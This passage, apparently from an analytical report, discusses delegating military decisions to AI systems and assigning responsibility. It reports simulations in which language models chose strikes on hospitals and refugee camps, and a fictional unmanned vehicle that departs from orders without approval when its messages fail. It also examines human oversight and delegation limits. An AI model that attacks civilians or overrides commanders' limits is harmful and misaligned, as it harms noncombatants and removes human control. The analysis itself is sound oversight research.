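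A system that imitates a person also gives that person a poor second opinion. If a medic tends to underestimate internal injuries in patients who are talking calmly, a system that imitates her may repeat the mistake, so its agreement with her would add little independent evidence. Researchers could test whether people trust a system for its likeness to them or for its competence by offering participants two systems, one that shares their values but makes medical errors and one that has different values but makes none. If participants preferred the first, their trust would be a bad guide to whether an army should use it.

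### Favouring one's own unit

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another, whichever side they belong to. Affiliation focus and merit focus measure how willing a medic is to use other reasons. A system that imitates her faithfully may therefore reproduce a breach of the law.

Adams and colleagues describe a case that comes close to this. An army medical tent receives two patients, a soldier from the medic's unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the thigh. The rules of engagement require neutral treatment of American and non-American casualties. The unsteered system mentions these rules and treats the enemy. The researchers then set a target of 90 out of 100 for in-group bias. The language model scores treating the American at 100 and treating the enemy at 0,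 so the formula selects the American.

Treating the American first might be the right medical decision, since internal injuries can kill quickly, but the formula did not select him for that reason. If the two men had each other's wounds and the scores stayed the same, the system would still rank him first. The conflict with Article 12 would be clearer if the bomber in the earlier example were an enemy soldier, because there the system passed over the more urgent patient.

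Affiliation focus could be defended on the grounds that, as Dstl describes it, it concerns a choice between patients with comparable injuries. If two soldiers need treatment equally urgently, medical reasons cannot determine who goes first. Even so, always choosing one's own soldier is hard to reconcile with a rule that admits only medical reasons, and drawing lots would be safer. Developers could also have the software rank patients by urgency first and apply a medic's profile only to questions the law leaves open, such as whether to search for more casualties. The ethical governor likewise applies its prohibitions first.

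The measurements could improve accountability in another way. A medic who quietly favours her own unit leaves little evidence and may not know she does it, but a written target of 90 is evidence against whoever approved it. If the test shows that a medic has a strong bias, the army can retrain her, which would be better than copying the bias into a machine that treats hundreds of patients.

### What a profile leaves to the language model

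When a choice involves none of the four attributes in a profile, a steered system's decision depends largely on the tendencies of the underlying language model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* illustrates what these tendencies can be when models choose military targets. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On every turn, each nation could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five strikes on "dual-use" sites, such as railway stations, and five on civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

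| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns would make 252 choices. A player who picked at random would strike civilian targets 42 times, so all three models mostly avoided them. But intentionally attacking a hospital or a refugee camp is normally a grave crime, so averaging even one such strike per simulated war is alarming. Llama 3.1 made significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini 2.5. The other differences between models in civilian and dual-use strikes could be due to chance.

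The choices also became more destructive as the simulations went on. The study gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty figure based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average figure for the strikes models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test of separate dilemmas, like the one that produces a medic's profile, could easily miss a tendency that develops over many turns.

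These numbers are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what would happen in a war. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no human players faced the same scenarios. All three models are also old now. The study's broader conclusion, that choosing a model means choosing a legal and moral risk profile, does not depend on the exact figures. An officer who approves a system steered by a profile of her own values is also responsible for the choice of model, which determines how the system behaves in situations her profile does not cover.

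### Stating in advance what a system may do

A commander can write down what she authorises instead of having researchers infer her preferences. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls such a document an advance control directive. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. She proposes these directives for machines that people cannot supervise in real time because the machines are too fast (automated cyber defences), too slow (an underwater drone on a long patrol) or too numerous (a swarm).

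The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and experienced operators. Together they work through scenarios in a simulator, which slows down the cyber attack and speeds up the patrol so that the commander can follow each choice at a human pace. She then decides which missions, conditions and actions to authorise. Once deployed, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the directive's scenarios and carries out only the actions the directive allows. When communications resume, it sends the commander a record of what it did.

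The directive would describe the machine and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, the legal obligations that apply, and who is responsible for what. The manufacturer would be responsible for the functions it designed, and the commander for the behaviour she authorised. Devitt suggests that a more senior commander should also understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. The directive must also cover failures to act. For example, an unmanned vessel on a secret patrol might pass a stranded boat with civilians aboard, and the commander should have decided beforehand whether the vessel may reveal its position to help them.

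A commander's signature is not enough to make her responsible. In medicine, a patient's consent may be invalid if her doctors misled her or left out important facts. Devitt applies the same principle to a commander whose staff give her only the information that suits their plan. An investigator would therefore ask whether the commander signed, what she knew and how long she had to consider it.

Medical experience with advance care directives is discouraging, as Devitt acknowledges. They have helped in some settings, but there is much evidence that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions and choices change in unforeseen ways. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine's functions and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. That consistency is useful only in situations the directive covers. In other situations, a machine that cannot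 deviate would carry out an order that no longer made sense, such as an attack on the refugees' bridge. A directive therefore needs a safe default for unfamiliar situations, and the machine must be able to recognise them.

The analogy also fails because a patient has special authority over her own body, whereas a commander authorises harm to people who never agreed to it. A commander's directive can establish who answers for an attack without making the attack acceptable. Devitt does not claim otherwise. She argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should set out the justification.

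### Answering for a copy's decision

Suppose a medic takes the attribute test in January. In June, while she is asleep, a system steered to her profile treats a lightly wounded soldier from her unit and lets an enemy soldier bleed to death. She might well have done the same, but she did not make the decision or know that the system was making it on her behalf, and people are not guilty of acts merely because they would have committed them. The officer who deployed the system should be held responsible for the decision, along with whoever set the target profile without a check for medical urgency.

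Now suppose that she has read the system's decisions in fifty trial cases, approved the profile, and left the system in charge for the night. She has delegated the task, which puts her much closer to the brigade commander who gives an artillery officer authority to fire. If she knew that the system departed from its target in about 15% of test dilemmas, as the best one in Hu and colleagues' experiments did, she also accepted that risk, so she cannot excuse herself by saying that the fatal choice was one of the 15%. A paper published by HCSS argues similarly that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons leaves no gap in moral responsibility, even if it leaves one in legal responsibility.

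In the second case, she is responsible because she decided to use the system, and she would be just as responsible if it had copied somebody else. The system's likeness to her matters mainly as evidence of what she could have expected. If it repeats a bias that she knew she had, she can hardly claim that the result surprised her. Nor can she defend the choice by saying that the system did what she would have done, because she might have been wrong.

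Imitating a particular medic could also give the officer who deploys the system an excuse. He might tell an inquiry that the system only applied the judgement of the experienced medic named on the profile. She would then be a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a decision she took no part in. An army could guard against this by requiring her consent for each use of the profile, giving the profile an expiry date, and recording the officer who ordered its use separately from the person it imitates.

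## When it is rational to delegate a decision to a machine

The medics in DARPA's programme preferred machines that chose as they did, but this does not show that delegating the decision would lead to better results. Economists, who treat that as a separate question, call the person who may delegate a decision the principal and whoever receives it the agent. The agent often knows more than the principal but has somewhat different aims, so the principal has to weigh what she would gain from the agent's information against what she would lose from the agent's choices.

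### Better information and different aims

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent each investigate a set of possible projects and learn either everything about them or nothing. The principal learns everything with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that to her on average. The closer their aims, the higher α is.

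If she keeps formal authority, she chooses her favourite project when she is informed and otherwise accepts his proposal. If she delegates, he chooses his favourite when he is informed and otherwise accepts hers. Leaving out the cost of investigating, her expected benefits are:

- keeping authority: E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B;
- delegating: e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B.

Suppose a brigade commander has a 30% chance of learning enough about the possible targets, her artillery officer has a 60% chance, α is 0.7 and B is 10. Keeping authority is worth 5.94 and delegating is worth 5.40. The difference comes entirely from cases where both are informed, because who decides matters only in those cases. But an officer whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. If delegation raised his chance of being informed to 80% and she investigated as much as before, delegating would be worth 6.20,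 so she would do better to delegate.

A classifier does not work harder when nobody can overrule it, so the argument that delegation increases the delegate's effort applies only to people. Delegating to a machine might even reduce human effort, since an analyst whose objections cannot stop a strike has less reason to look for evidence.

Rubber-stamping can also be rational in the model. A principal who has learned nothing about the projects does best to accept the agent's proposal, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. Aghion and Tirole argue that overload and urgency move real authority to subordinates in this way. A duty officer with ten strike requests and two minutes for each has formal authority over all of them, but the software that proposed them has most of the real authority.

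Contingent delegation is an intermediate arrangement in which the agent acts without approval but the principal can stop him at a cost. She intervenes only when the expected loss from letting him act is greater than that cost. A human on the loop is in the principal's position. If stopping an armed drone means losing sight of a whole road, its supervisor may reasonably let a doubtful strike go ahead.

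Instead of delegating, a principal can ask the agent what he knows and then decide for herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating is better as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent with different aims has a reason to distort his report, and the principal may lose more from a distorted report than from letting him make a slightly different choice than she would. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. But Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, showed that asking can be better than delegating if the principal can limit the precision of the agent's information.

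Armies have this kind of control over software, because they choose its sensors and can require it to report probabilities. Career ambition also can't lead a classifier to exaggerate, although the company selling it may have a reason to exaggerate its accuracy. The case for delegating a decision instead of asking for information is therefore weaker for a machine than for an ambitious officer, at least when there is time to ask.

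### Delegating every decision

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, extend the analysis to AI systems whose beliefs and values the principal does not fully know. They consider the machine's accuracy, its value alignment (how closely its objectives match the principal's) and its reach (the acts available to it).

They begin with a machine that shares the principal's values. In that case, she should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she "totally trusts" the machine, a result that Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. Total trust means that for any quantity X and any number t:

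her expectation of X, given that the machine expects X to be at least t, is at least t.

Suppose a classifier gives some vehicles a 0.95 probability of being rocket launchers, but only 69% of them are. A commander who knows this does not totally trust the classifier. If her threshold for striking is 0.8, its overconfidence leads to strikes she would reject. If her threshold is 0.5, the overconfidence does not change the decision, because 0.69 also exceeds the threshold.

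When the machine's values may differ from the principal's, the requirement is stricter. The principal should delegate every decision only if the machine shares every preference between acts that she would have after learning its beliefs and values.

The proof uses any disagreement between the commander and the machine to construct a decision that she should keep. Suppose she thinks a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed launcher, while the machine's software weights it only twice as heavily. Both would make the same choice about a vehicle with a launcher probability of 0.5 or 0.9, but between 0.67 and 0.80 the machine would strike and she would not. If a decision affects only vehicles in this range, delegating it can only make things worse by her standards. Since the theorem covers every decision anyone could construct, one such case is enough to rule out delegating everything.

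When the principal delegates a narrower set of decisions, it can be rational for her to do so despite more disagreement with the agent. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely will face a bet on rain at odds she does not yet know. The agent gives rain a 60% chance whenever it is going to rain and a 40% chance whenever it is not. She should let him decide whether to take the bet, whatever the odds turn out to be, because he errs only by being too cautious. Yet if she learned that his estimate was 60%, she would know that rain was certain and would want to accept bets that he refuses.

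These results assume that both parties have consistent preferences and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may do neither. They argue that if delegating everything is hard to justify for a transparent and rational machine, it must be harder for an opaque one. This seems right, but opacity also means that a commander cannot simply look up a real system's values and check them against hers.

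### Delegating one kind of decision

A commander deciding whether to delegate strikes on one road needs only to compare expected losses over the vehicles she is likely to see there. Suppose a missed launcher counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong strike as a loss of 4, and 200 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers. If nobody strikes, the loss is 200, or 0.20 per vehicle. If the machine strikes every vehicle it flags, it misses 20 launchers and hits 80 other vehicles, so the loss is 20 + 320 = 340, or 0.34 per vehicle, which is worse than never striking. If the analyst must confirm each flag from her own evidence, the headquarters misses 56 launchers and hits 16 other vehicles, so the loss is 56 + 64 = 120, or 0.12 per vehicle.

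Suppose engineers then reduce the rate at which the classifier flags harmless vehicles from 10% to 1%.

| Conditions | Nobody strikes | Machine strikes on every flag | Analyst must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false flags | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1% false flags | 0.20 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| 1% false flags, but only one vehicle in 20 is a launcher | 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.022 |

With 1% false flags, the machine alone does best on the original road, even if its software counts a wrong strike as only twice as bad as a missed launcher. The odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher are now 22.5 to 1, which exceeds both the machine's ratio of 2 and the commander's ratio of 4, so both justify a strike. The old odds of 2.25 to 1 exceeded only the machine's ratio. The two ratios still differ, but better accuracy has made that misalignment harmless on this road.

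Requiring the analyst's confirmation now does slightly more harm than good. In every 1,000 vehicles, she would block 36 correct strikes and about six wrong ones. Her veto does harm only because she makes honest mistakes, whereas the veto in Dessein's model did harm because aims conflicted. Removing her raises wrong strikes from about two to eight, which the commander accepts in return for hitting 36 more launchers. If the commander thought a wrong strike was six times as bad as a missed launcher, she should keep the analyst.

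Delegation may also change which decisions arise. For example, a drone can watch roads that no patrol would reach. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare the decisions the principal would face with those the machine would face, counting gains from correct decisions as well as losses from mistakes. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each may open a box if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice can reach three boxes. Bob can reach the same three, plus two that never contain a loss. If each is equally likely to face any box within reach, Alice gains 0.67 on average and Bob gains 1.90, so she should let Bob decide, even if he charges a small fee.

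Using a machine in more places can also make delegation worse. On a quiet road where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, striking every vehicle the improved classifier flags would cause a loss of 0.041 per vehicle, compared with 0.010 if nobody struck. Letting the drone patrol that road as well would therefore be a mistake, even though delegation is rational where it already patrols.

A commander often has to delegate by category, such as all vehicles on one road after dark, because examining each vehicle first would defeat the purpose of delegating. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) models a person who cannot distinguish some cases from others. For each group of cases that look the same to her, she compares her average performance with the machine's and delegates either all of them or none. A delegated category may therefore include cases that she would have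 handled better herself.

Greenwood and colleagues show that the best machine to delegate to may not be the one that performs best on its own. In their example, if people never use flight-booking software for business trips, its designer should concentrate on personal trips, even if the software gets worse at booking business ones. A classifier redesigned for night traffic might likewise become less accurate by day, so an officer who later used it by day could not rely on the error rates measured at night.

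### Limits written into orders

Armies already limit what they delegate to people. Under mission command, which has origins in the Prussian army, a commander states the purpose of a mission, the result she wants and the risk she will accept, and her subordinates decide how to achieve that result. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes commanding machines in the same way. It shares its main title with Devitt's paper, but Devitt's directives list the authorised actions, whereas under this proposal the machine would work out its own actions within the commander's intent.

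They illustrate this with a fictional evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, and the threat of anti-aircraft missiles keeps helicopters away, so the commander sends him to hospital in an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a well-hidden one that is slow and steep. She chooses the second and gives these orders:

- put concealment before speed;
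- report at once if the risk of detection rises above the normal limit;
- if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, notify her with a recommendation.

On a dusty track, the vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey and needs no approval. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through at first, so it takes the detour without waiting for approval. The commander receives the report when the vehicle is already partway round, and approves the change.

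Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative, the independent action a commander expects from a good subordinate. It may well be the right choice for an ambulance carrying a patient in stable condition. If an armed drone followed the same rule, an enemy could remove the commander's limits by jamming her radio. Her order would have to specify what the machine does when it gets no reply, and for strikes on possible launchers the safer default is to hold fire. Her approval came after the vehicle had taken the detour, so it shows only that she agreed with it.

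A similar order for the launcher case might allow strikes on flagged vehicles on one road, between dusk and dawn, for two nights. It would limit the place because the proportion of launchers differs between roads, and the time because the enemy may change its tactics. The commander's risk posture would be her ratio of 4, which the software would have to use instead of its default. The order could also require the machine to stop and report if it lost contact or if the proportion of flagged vehicles changed sharply. If the machine can pass parts of its task to others, as Hepworth and colleagues envisage, the order must state whether each limit applies to every machine separately or to all of them together.

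Very little of their proposal is formal yet. The 5% limit is a number, but the rest of the order is in ordinary language, and they acknowledge that a real system would need a version that a machine can process. They conclude from the story that machines can follow a commander's intent and exercise bounded initiative. The story is weak evidence for this, because they wrote it so that the machine interpreted the order correctly. An experiment would have to give the same order to a real system, block its messages, and see what it did.

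### Limits built into software

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes a model called Synthesized Command and Control, which gives machines more autonomy when time is short and involves people more when the risk is high. The model requires outputs that people can understand, logs that investigators can audit, and human checkpoints when a situation escalates past set thresholds. The paper warns that highly autonomous systems can diffuse responsibility and make it impossible to attribute an action to anyone.

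*Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense a month later by the same two researchers, gives a more mathematical version. They argue that asking a human to approve a strike comes too late, because by then software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They say a commander should instead build her preferences into the software from the start. The model represents the machine's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is frequency. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum to produce the governed behaviour, S(f), much as an audio equaliser can turn down the treble and leave the bass alone.

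It is unclear how to apply this to a decision about force. Suppose an ambulance drives up beside a launcher just before a strike. The rule against hitting ambulances never changes, so it belongs with the low frequencies, but obeying it requires an immediate reaction, which belongs with the high ones. A weighting that suppressed quick reactions to keep the machine steady might also suppress the order to abort. The article also defines S(f) inconsistently, as the system's actual behaviour in the text and as "supervisory constraints" in a caption. Annett and Giordano report no test and are still developing the mathematics, using fuzzy logic, which allows control to be shared by degrees.

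*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* gives a more definite rule for adjusting delegated authority over time:

rate of change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Here "trust" is the operator's trust in the machine, and "shared awareness" is how closely their pictures of the mission match. The last term is supposed to reduce the machine's authority when conditions are uncertain. At the start of the simulated strike, trust is 0.40, shared awareness is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18. At those levels of trust and awareness, authority would fall only if uncertainty exceeded 1.07, which is impossible if uncertainty is measured from 0 to 1, as the other quantities appear to be. In the simulation, authority falls sharply only after trust collapses.

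The equation also leaves out the machine's error rates and the consequences of a mistake. If an operator trusted a machine and agreed with its assessment of the battle, the rule would give the machine more authority even if both were wrong. The simulation covers one hypothetical strike, and nobody has tested the rule with real operators.

### When the enemy changes the error rates

Hepworth and colleagues list a thinking adversary among the features that distinguish military robotics from civilian robotics. Such an adversary can make past error rates unreliable. Suppose the enemy notices that launchers on one road are being destroyed and fits dummy launch rails to ordinary lorries. If this raises the false-flag rate from 1% to 6%, the machine's loss per vehicle rises from 0.052 to 0.212, which is more than the loss from never striking. With the analyst's confirmation, the loss would be 0.094,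 provided the lorries did not also deceive her sources.

Even a small suspicion of deception can be enough for the commander to bring the analyst back, although delegation seemed clearly justified on test results. Requiring confirmation is better than leaving the machine alone if the false-flag rate is above about 1.4%. If she thinks the rate is either 1% or 6%, the expected false-flag rate exceeds that threshold when the probability of 6% is just over 8%.

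She may have trouble noticing the deception. If 100 vehicles pass each day, the machine would flag about 23 instead of 19, and the daily number normally varies by about four. In four days it would strike about 19 harmless vehicles instead of three. Inspecting the wrecks would reveal the change much sooner, because the proportion of harmless vehicles among them would rise from 4% to 21%. Her order should therefore include reporting triggers based on both confirmed mistakes and the number of flags. Confirming mistakes requires someone to examine the wrecks, which may be impossible in enemy territory.

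One can also decide whether to delegate by trying both options and comparing the results. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chose between deciding for herself and delegating, and who increasingly favoured whichever had worked better. She usually settled on the right choice, but each option in the simulation had a fixed average reward. An enemy who adapts to the machine would change that average while she was still learning it. Learning by trial and error also becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, as Herrmann and colleagues accept, and in the launcher case some trials would kill innocent people.

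### Who answers for a rational delegation

The theory assumes a single principal who sets the values, estimates the probabilities and bears the losses. In an army, a policy office may set the ratio of 4, testers may supply the error rates and a field commander may decide to remove the analyst. The people in the wrongly struck vehicles bear most of the loss but had no say in the ratio. A calculation can show that delegating was reasonable by the principal's standards without showing which of these officials has to explain a death.

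Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no responsibility gap, because people always make a chain of decisions before a military machine goes into action. They are right about the chain, but it may have included no one who understood the machine well enough to meet the tracing condition.

A written comparison of losses could help assign responsibility if one officer had to approve all of it. Her approval would record that she expected and accepted eight wrong strikes for every 1,000 vehicles. After a wrong strike, she would have to answer for the decision to delegate, even though she never saw the vehicle. An inquiry could ask whether anyone had tested the classifier on that road, whether she had considered decoys, and whether she had suspended the delegation when a reporting trigger required it.

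## Measuring how much of an outcome is due to the human

After a wrong strike, investigators may want to know how much of it was due to the person who confirmed the target and how much to the software that flagged it. Researchers have proposed two families of measure. Information-theoretic measures use data from many decisions to calculate how far a person's choices vary independently of the machine's output. Counterfactual measures are applied to a single event, to assess whether it would have turned out differently if the person had acted differently. The two can give opposite results for an analyst who approves every target the classifier flags, who gets the lowest possible information-theoretic score but can get the highest possible counterfactual score.

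### Variation that the machine does not explain

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure causal responsibility with entropy, a number that expresses how uncertain an outcome is. If each possible outcome has probability p:

H = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over all outcomes)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once something else is known. Let Z be what the whole system does, such as strike or hold fire, and let M be everything the machine recorded, inferred and recommended. The human's responsibility is then:

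Resp(Z) = H(Z given M) ÷ H(Z)

If the machine's output always determines the result, no uncertainty remains and the human scores 0. If the output provides no information about the result, the human scores 1.

In the original launcher case, with a decision threshold of 0.8, the headquarters strikes only if the classifier flags a vehicle and the analyst confirms it from her own evidence. Her responsibility works out as follows:

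1. Of 1,000 vehicles, the headquarters strikes 160. The entropy of a 16% chance is 0.634 bits.
2. If the classifier does not flag a vehicle, there is no strike and no uncertainty.
3. If it does, which happens 26% of the time, the chance of a strike is 160 in 260, or 62%. The entropy of that is 0.961 bits.
4. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.26 × 0.961 = 0.250 bits.
5. The analyst's responsibility is 0.250 ÷ 0.634, or about 0.39.

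The table compares her with three other analysts. One always follows the flag, one tosses a coin after each flag, and one has mixed up two radio signals, so she approves exactly the flagged vehicles she should reject.

| Analyst's rule after a flag | Strikes per 1,000 vehicles | Wrong strikes | Loss per vehicle | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strike | 260 | 80 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Strike if her evidence confirms it | 160 | 16 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
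| Toss a coin | 130 | 40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Strike if her evidence contradicts it | 100 | 64 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The coin-tosser scores higher than the careful analyst, and the confused analyst scores highest although she makes the worst decisions. A high score is not evidence of good judgement, because the measure counts all variation that is independent of the machine, whether it comes from knowledge, carelessness or error.

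A low score is not evidence of bad judgement either. With the improved classifier, whose false-flag rate is 1%, the probability of a launcher after the analyst dissents is 0.85, which is still above the threshold. Her best policy is therefore to follow every flag, and her score drops to 0. If the commander then decided that a wrong strike was six times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold would rise to 0.86. The analyst's dissent would stop strikes again and her score would rise to 0.24, although her skill, attention and evidence would have been the same throughout.

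### Results for a weapon system

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a generic weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or not. An operator observes each object herself, sees the machine's classification and makes the final decision. The results depend mainly on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other objects. For both the operator and the machine, sensitivity is the number of standard deviations between the average reading for targets and the average reading for other objects.

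In their main calculation, one object in five is a target, as on the launcher road, and a wrong attack matters two-thirds as much as a missed target. The operator's responsibility is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If she is three times as sensitive as the machine, she is almost fully responsible. If both are equally good, her share is roughly 40–60%. It is higher when both are equally poor, because the machine's advice then helps her little and she relies on her own observation.

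Douer and Meyer report that these conclusions hold when the other settings change, provided that the operator and machine use the same weights for mistakes and the same estimate of how common targets are. If the weights are very different, the operator has reason to overrule even an excellent machine. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, her share rises from under 10% to 40–50% when one of them requires evidence more than ten times as strong as the other does.

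The launcher results fit this pattern. The original classifier is about 1.5 times as sensitive as the analyst, and the improved one about 2.1 times. The analyst's score falls to 0 because she can only answer yes or no, whereas the operator in the weapon model can require stronger evidence of her own before she overrules the machine.

The model can give a human in the loop and a human on the loop the same score, because both choose between attacking and aborting. The only difference is whether she has to press something to attack or to abort. But this assumes that she always chooses in time. Suppose the launcher analyst, working with the original classifier, has time to review only half the flagged vehicles. In the loop, the vehicles she doesn't reach are not attacked, so there are eight wrong strikes per 1,000 vehicles and her score is 0.58. On the loop, the missile hits those vehicles, which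 raises the number of wrong strikes to 48 and lowers her score to 0.25. The choice of loop therefore matters a great deal when an operator is tired or overloaded, but the model excludes such operators by assuming perfect rationality and full knowledge of the machine's error rates. Later experiments compared the model with what operators did and how responsible they felt.

### What a low score means for policy

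Douer and Meyer conclude that a general rule to keep a human in the loop is misleading, because the human may contribute almost nothing. They expect machines to surpass people at tasks such as telling combatants from civilians. Armies would then have to choose between full autonomy and deliberate limits on automation. If they compromised by keeping a person in the loop with an ever more capable machine, the person would serve mainly to satisfy regulations. She could also face unjustified legal liability and blame herself for deaths she did little to cause.

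The warning is fair for an analyst who has no evidence of her own. The policy conclusion is weaker, because entropy depends on how often the human changes the result, not on what is at stake. Suppose an analyst approves 999 of every 1,000 flags from the original classifier and rejects one because she sees that the vehicle is a school bus. Her responsibility score is less than half of 1%, but few people would consider her role a formality.

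The formula also credits the machine with everything the human and machine agree on. If the classifier and the analyst each identified every launcher perfectly and independently, the classifier's output would predict all her decisions, so she would score 0 even though she would have made the same decisions without it. An analyst who vetoes every strike has complete control over the outcome, but her score is undefined because the outcome never varies and the formula divides zero by zero.

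An army could still use the measure, because calculating it takes only a log of what the machine recommended and what the headquarters did. Auditors could look more closely at a post that scored near zero. They would then have to find out whether the analyst had stopped thinking or whether her evidence was too weak to outweigh an accurate machine. Setting a minimum score for analysts would reward arbitrary disagreement with the machine.

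### Whether a different choice would have changed the outcome

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the person's act. This test fails when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose two aircraft each fire a missile at a house, and the first missile destroys it a second before the other arrives. The second missile would have destroyed the house anyway, so by this test the first pilot did not cause its destruction.

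Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a definition of cause that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. It starts from a structural model, a list of variables with an equation for each that shows how it depends on the others. An act is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some contingency, meaning a supposed change in other variables. There are further conditions to exclude spurious causes, such as the missile that hit only rubble. If m is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the act:

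degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (m + 1)

An act that was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of his six voters could have changed the result alone by switching, so m is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so m is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

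The same calculation applies to three officers who decide whether to approve a strike.

| Approval rule | Vote | Degree for each officer who approved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 3–0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three must approve | 3–0 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Two of three must approve | 2–1 | 1 | 2 |
| One approval is enough | 3–0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each score is measured separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. If all three must approve, each could have stopped the strike alone, and no one's score falls because the others could have stopped it too. Under majority rule with a 3–0 vote, nobody could have stopped it alone, so each score is lower. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility", and it fits the scores in the table.

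The score has odd effects if people read it as a measure of guilt. When the third officer joins a 2–0 majority, the other two officers' scores drop from 1 to 1/2, although they have done nothing differently. If five officers decide by majority and all approve, each scores only 1/3. An army could lower everyone's degree of responsibility by adding approvers whose votes it did not need. Chockler and Halpern note that under American tort law, by contrast, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease because another also caused the injury. The injured person may recover the whole loss from whichever wrongdoer can pay.

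The analyst who follows every flag scores 0 on the entropy measure because she never departs from the machine's recommendation. But if the headquarters would have held fire had she refused to sign, her signature was critical to each wrong strike, and her degree of responsibility is 1. Both scores are correct because she could have stopped each strike but never exercised that power independently. An inquiry would need both scores to recognize her power over the strikes and how she used it.

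The degree also depends on how the modeller describes the event. In the two-missile case, the first pilot has a degree of 1 if the model allows for the second missile missing. If the modeller rules that out as unrealistic, the degree is 1/2, because the second pilot would have to hold fire before the first pilot's act became critical. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition that accounts for what is normal, which is known to affect what people call a cause. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. This finding gives some support for using the degree to describe people's judgements, but it does not show that those judgements are fair.

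### What the person believed

The degree of responsibility is calculated from the actual facts, but people have to act without knowing them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman who had the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought his own rifle was as likely as any other to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

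The degree of blame depends on whether the calculation uses the beliefs a person held or the beliefs he should have held. Suppose a duty officer strikes a harmless vehicle on the original classifier's flag alone. He wrongly believes that 90% of flagged vehicles are launchers, so his degree of blame is 0.10 by his own beliefs. It is 0.31 by the beliefs he would have reached with Bayes' rule. Chockler and Halpern give the similar case of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its published side effects. A lawyer would argue that the court should use the beliefs the doctor ought to have had.

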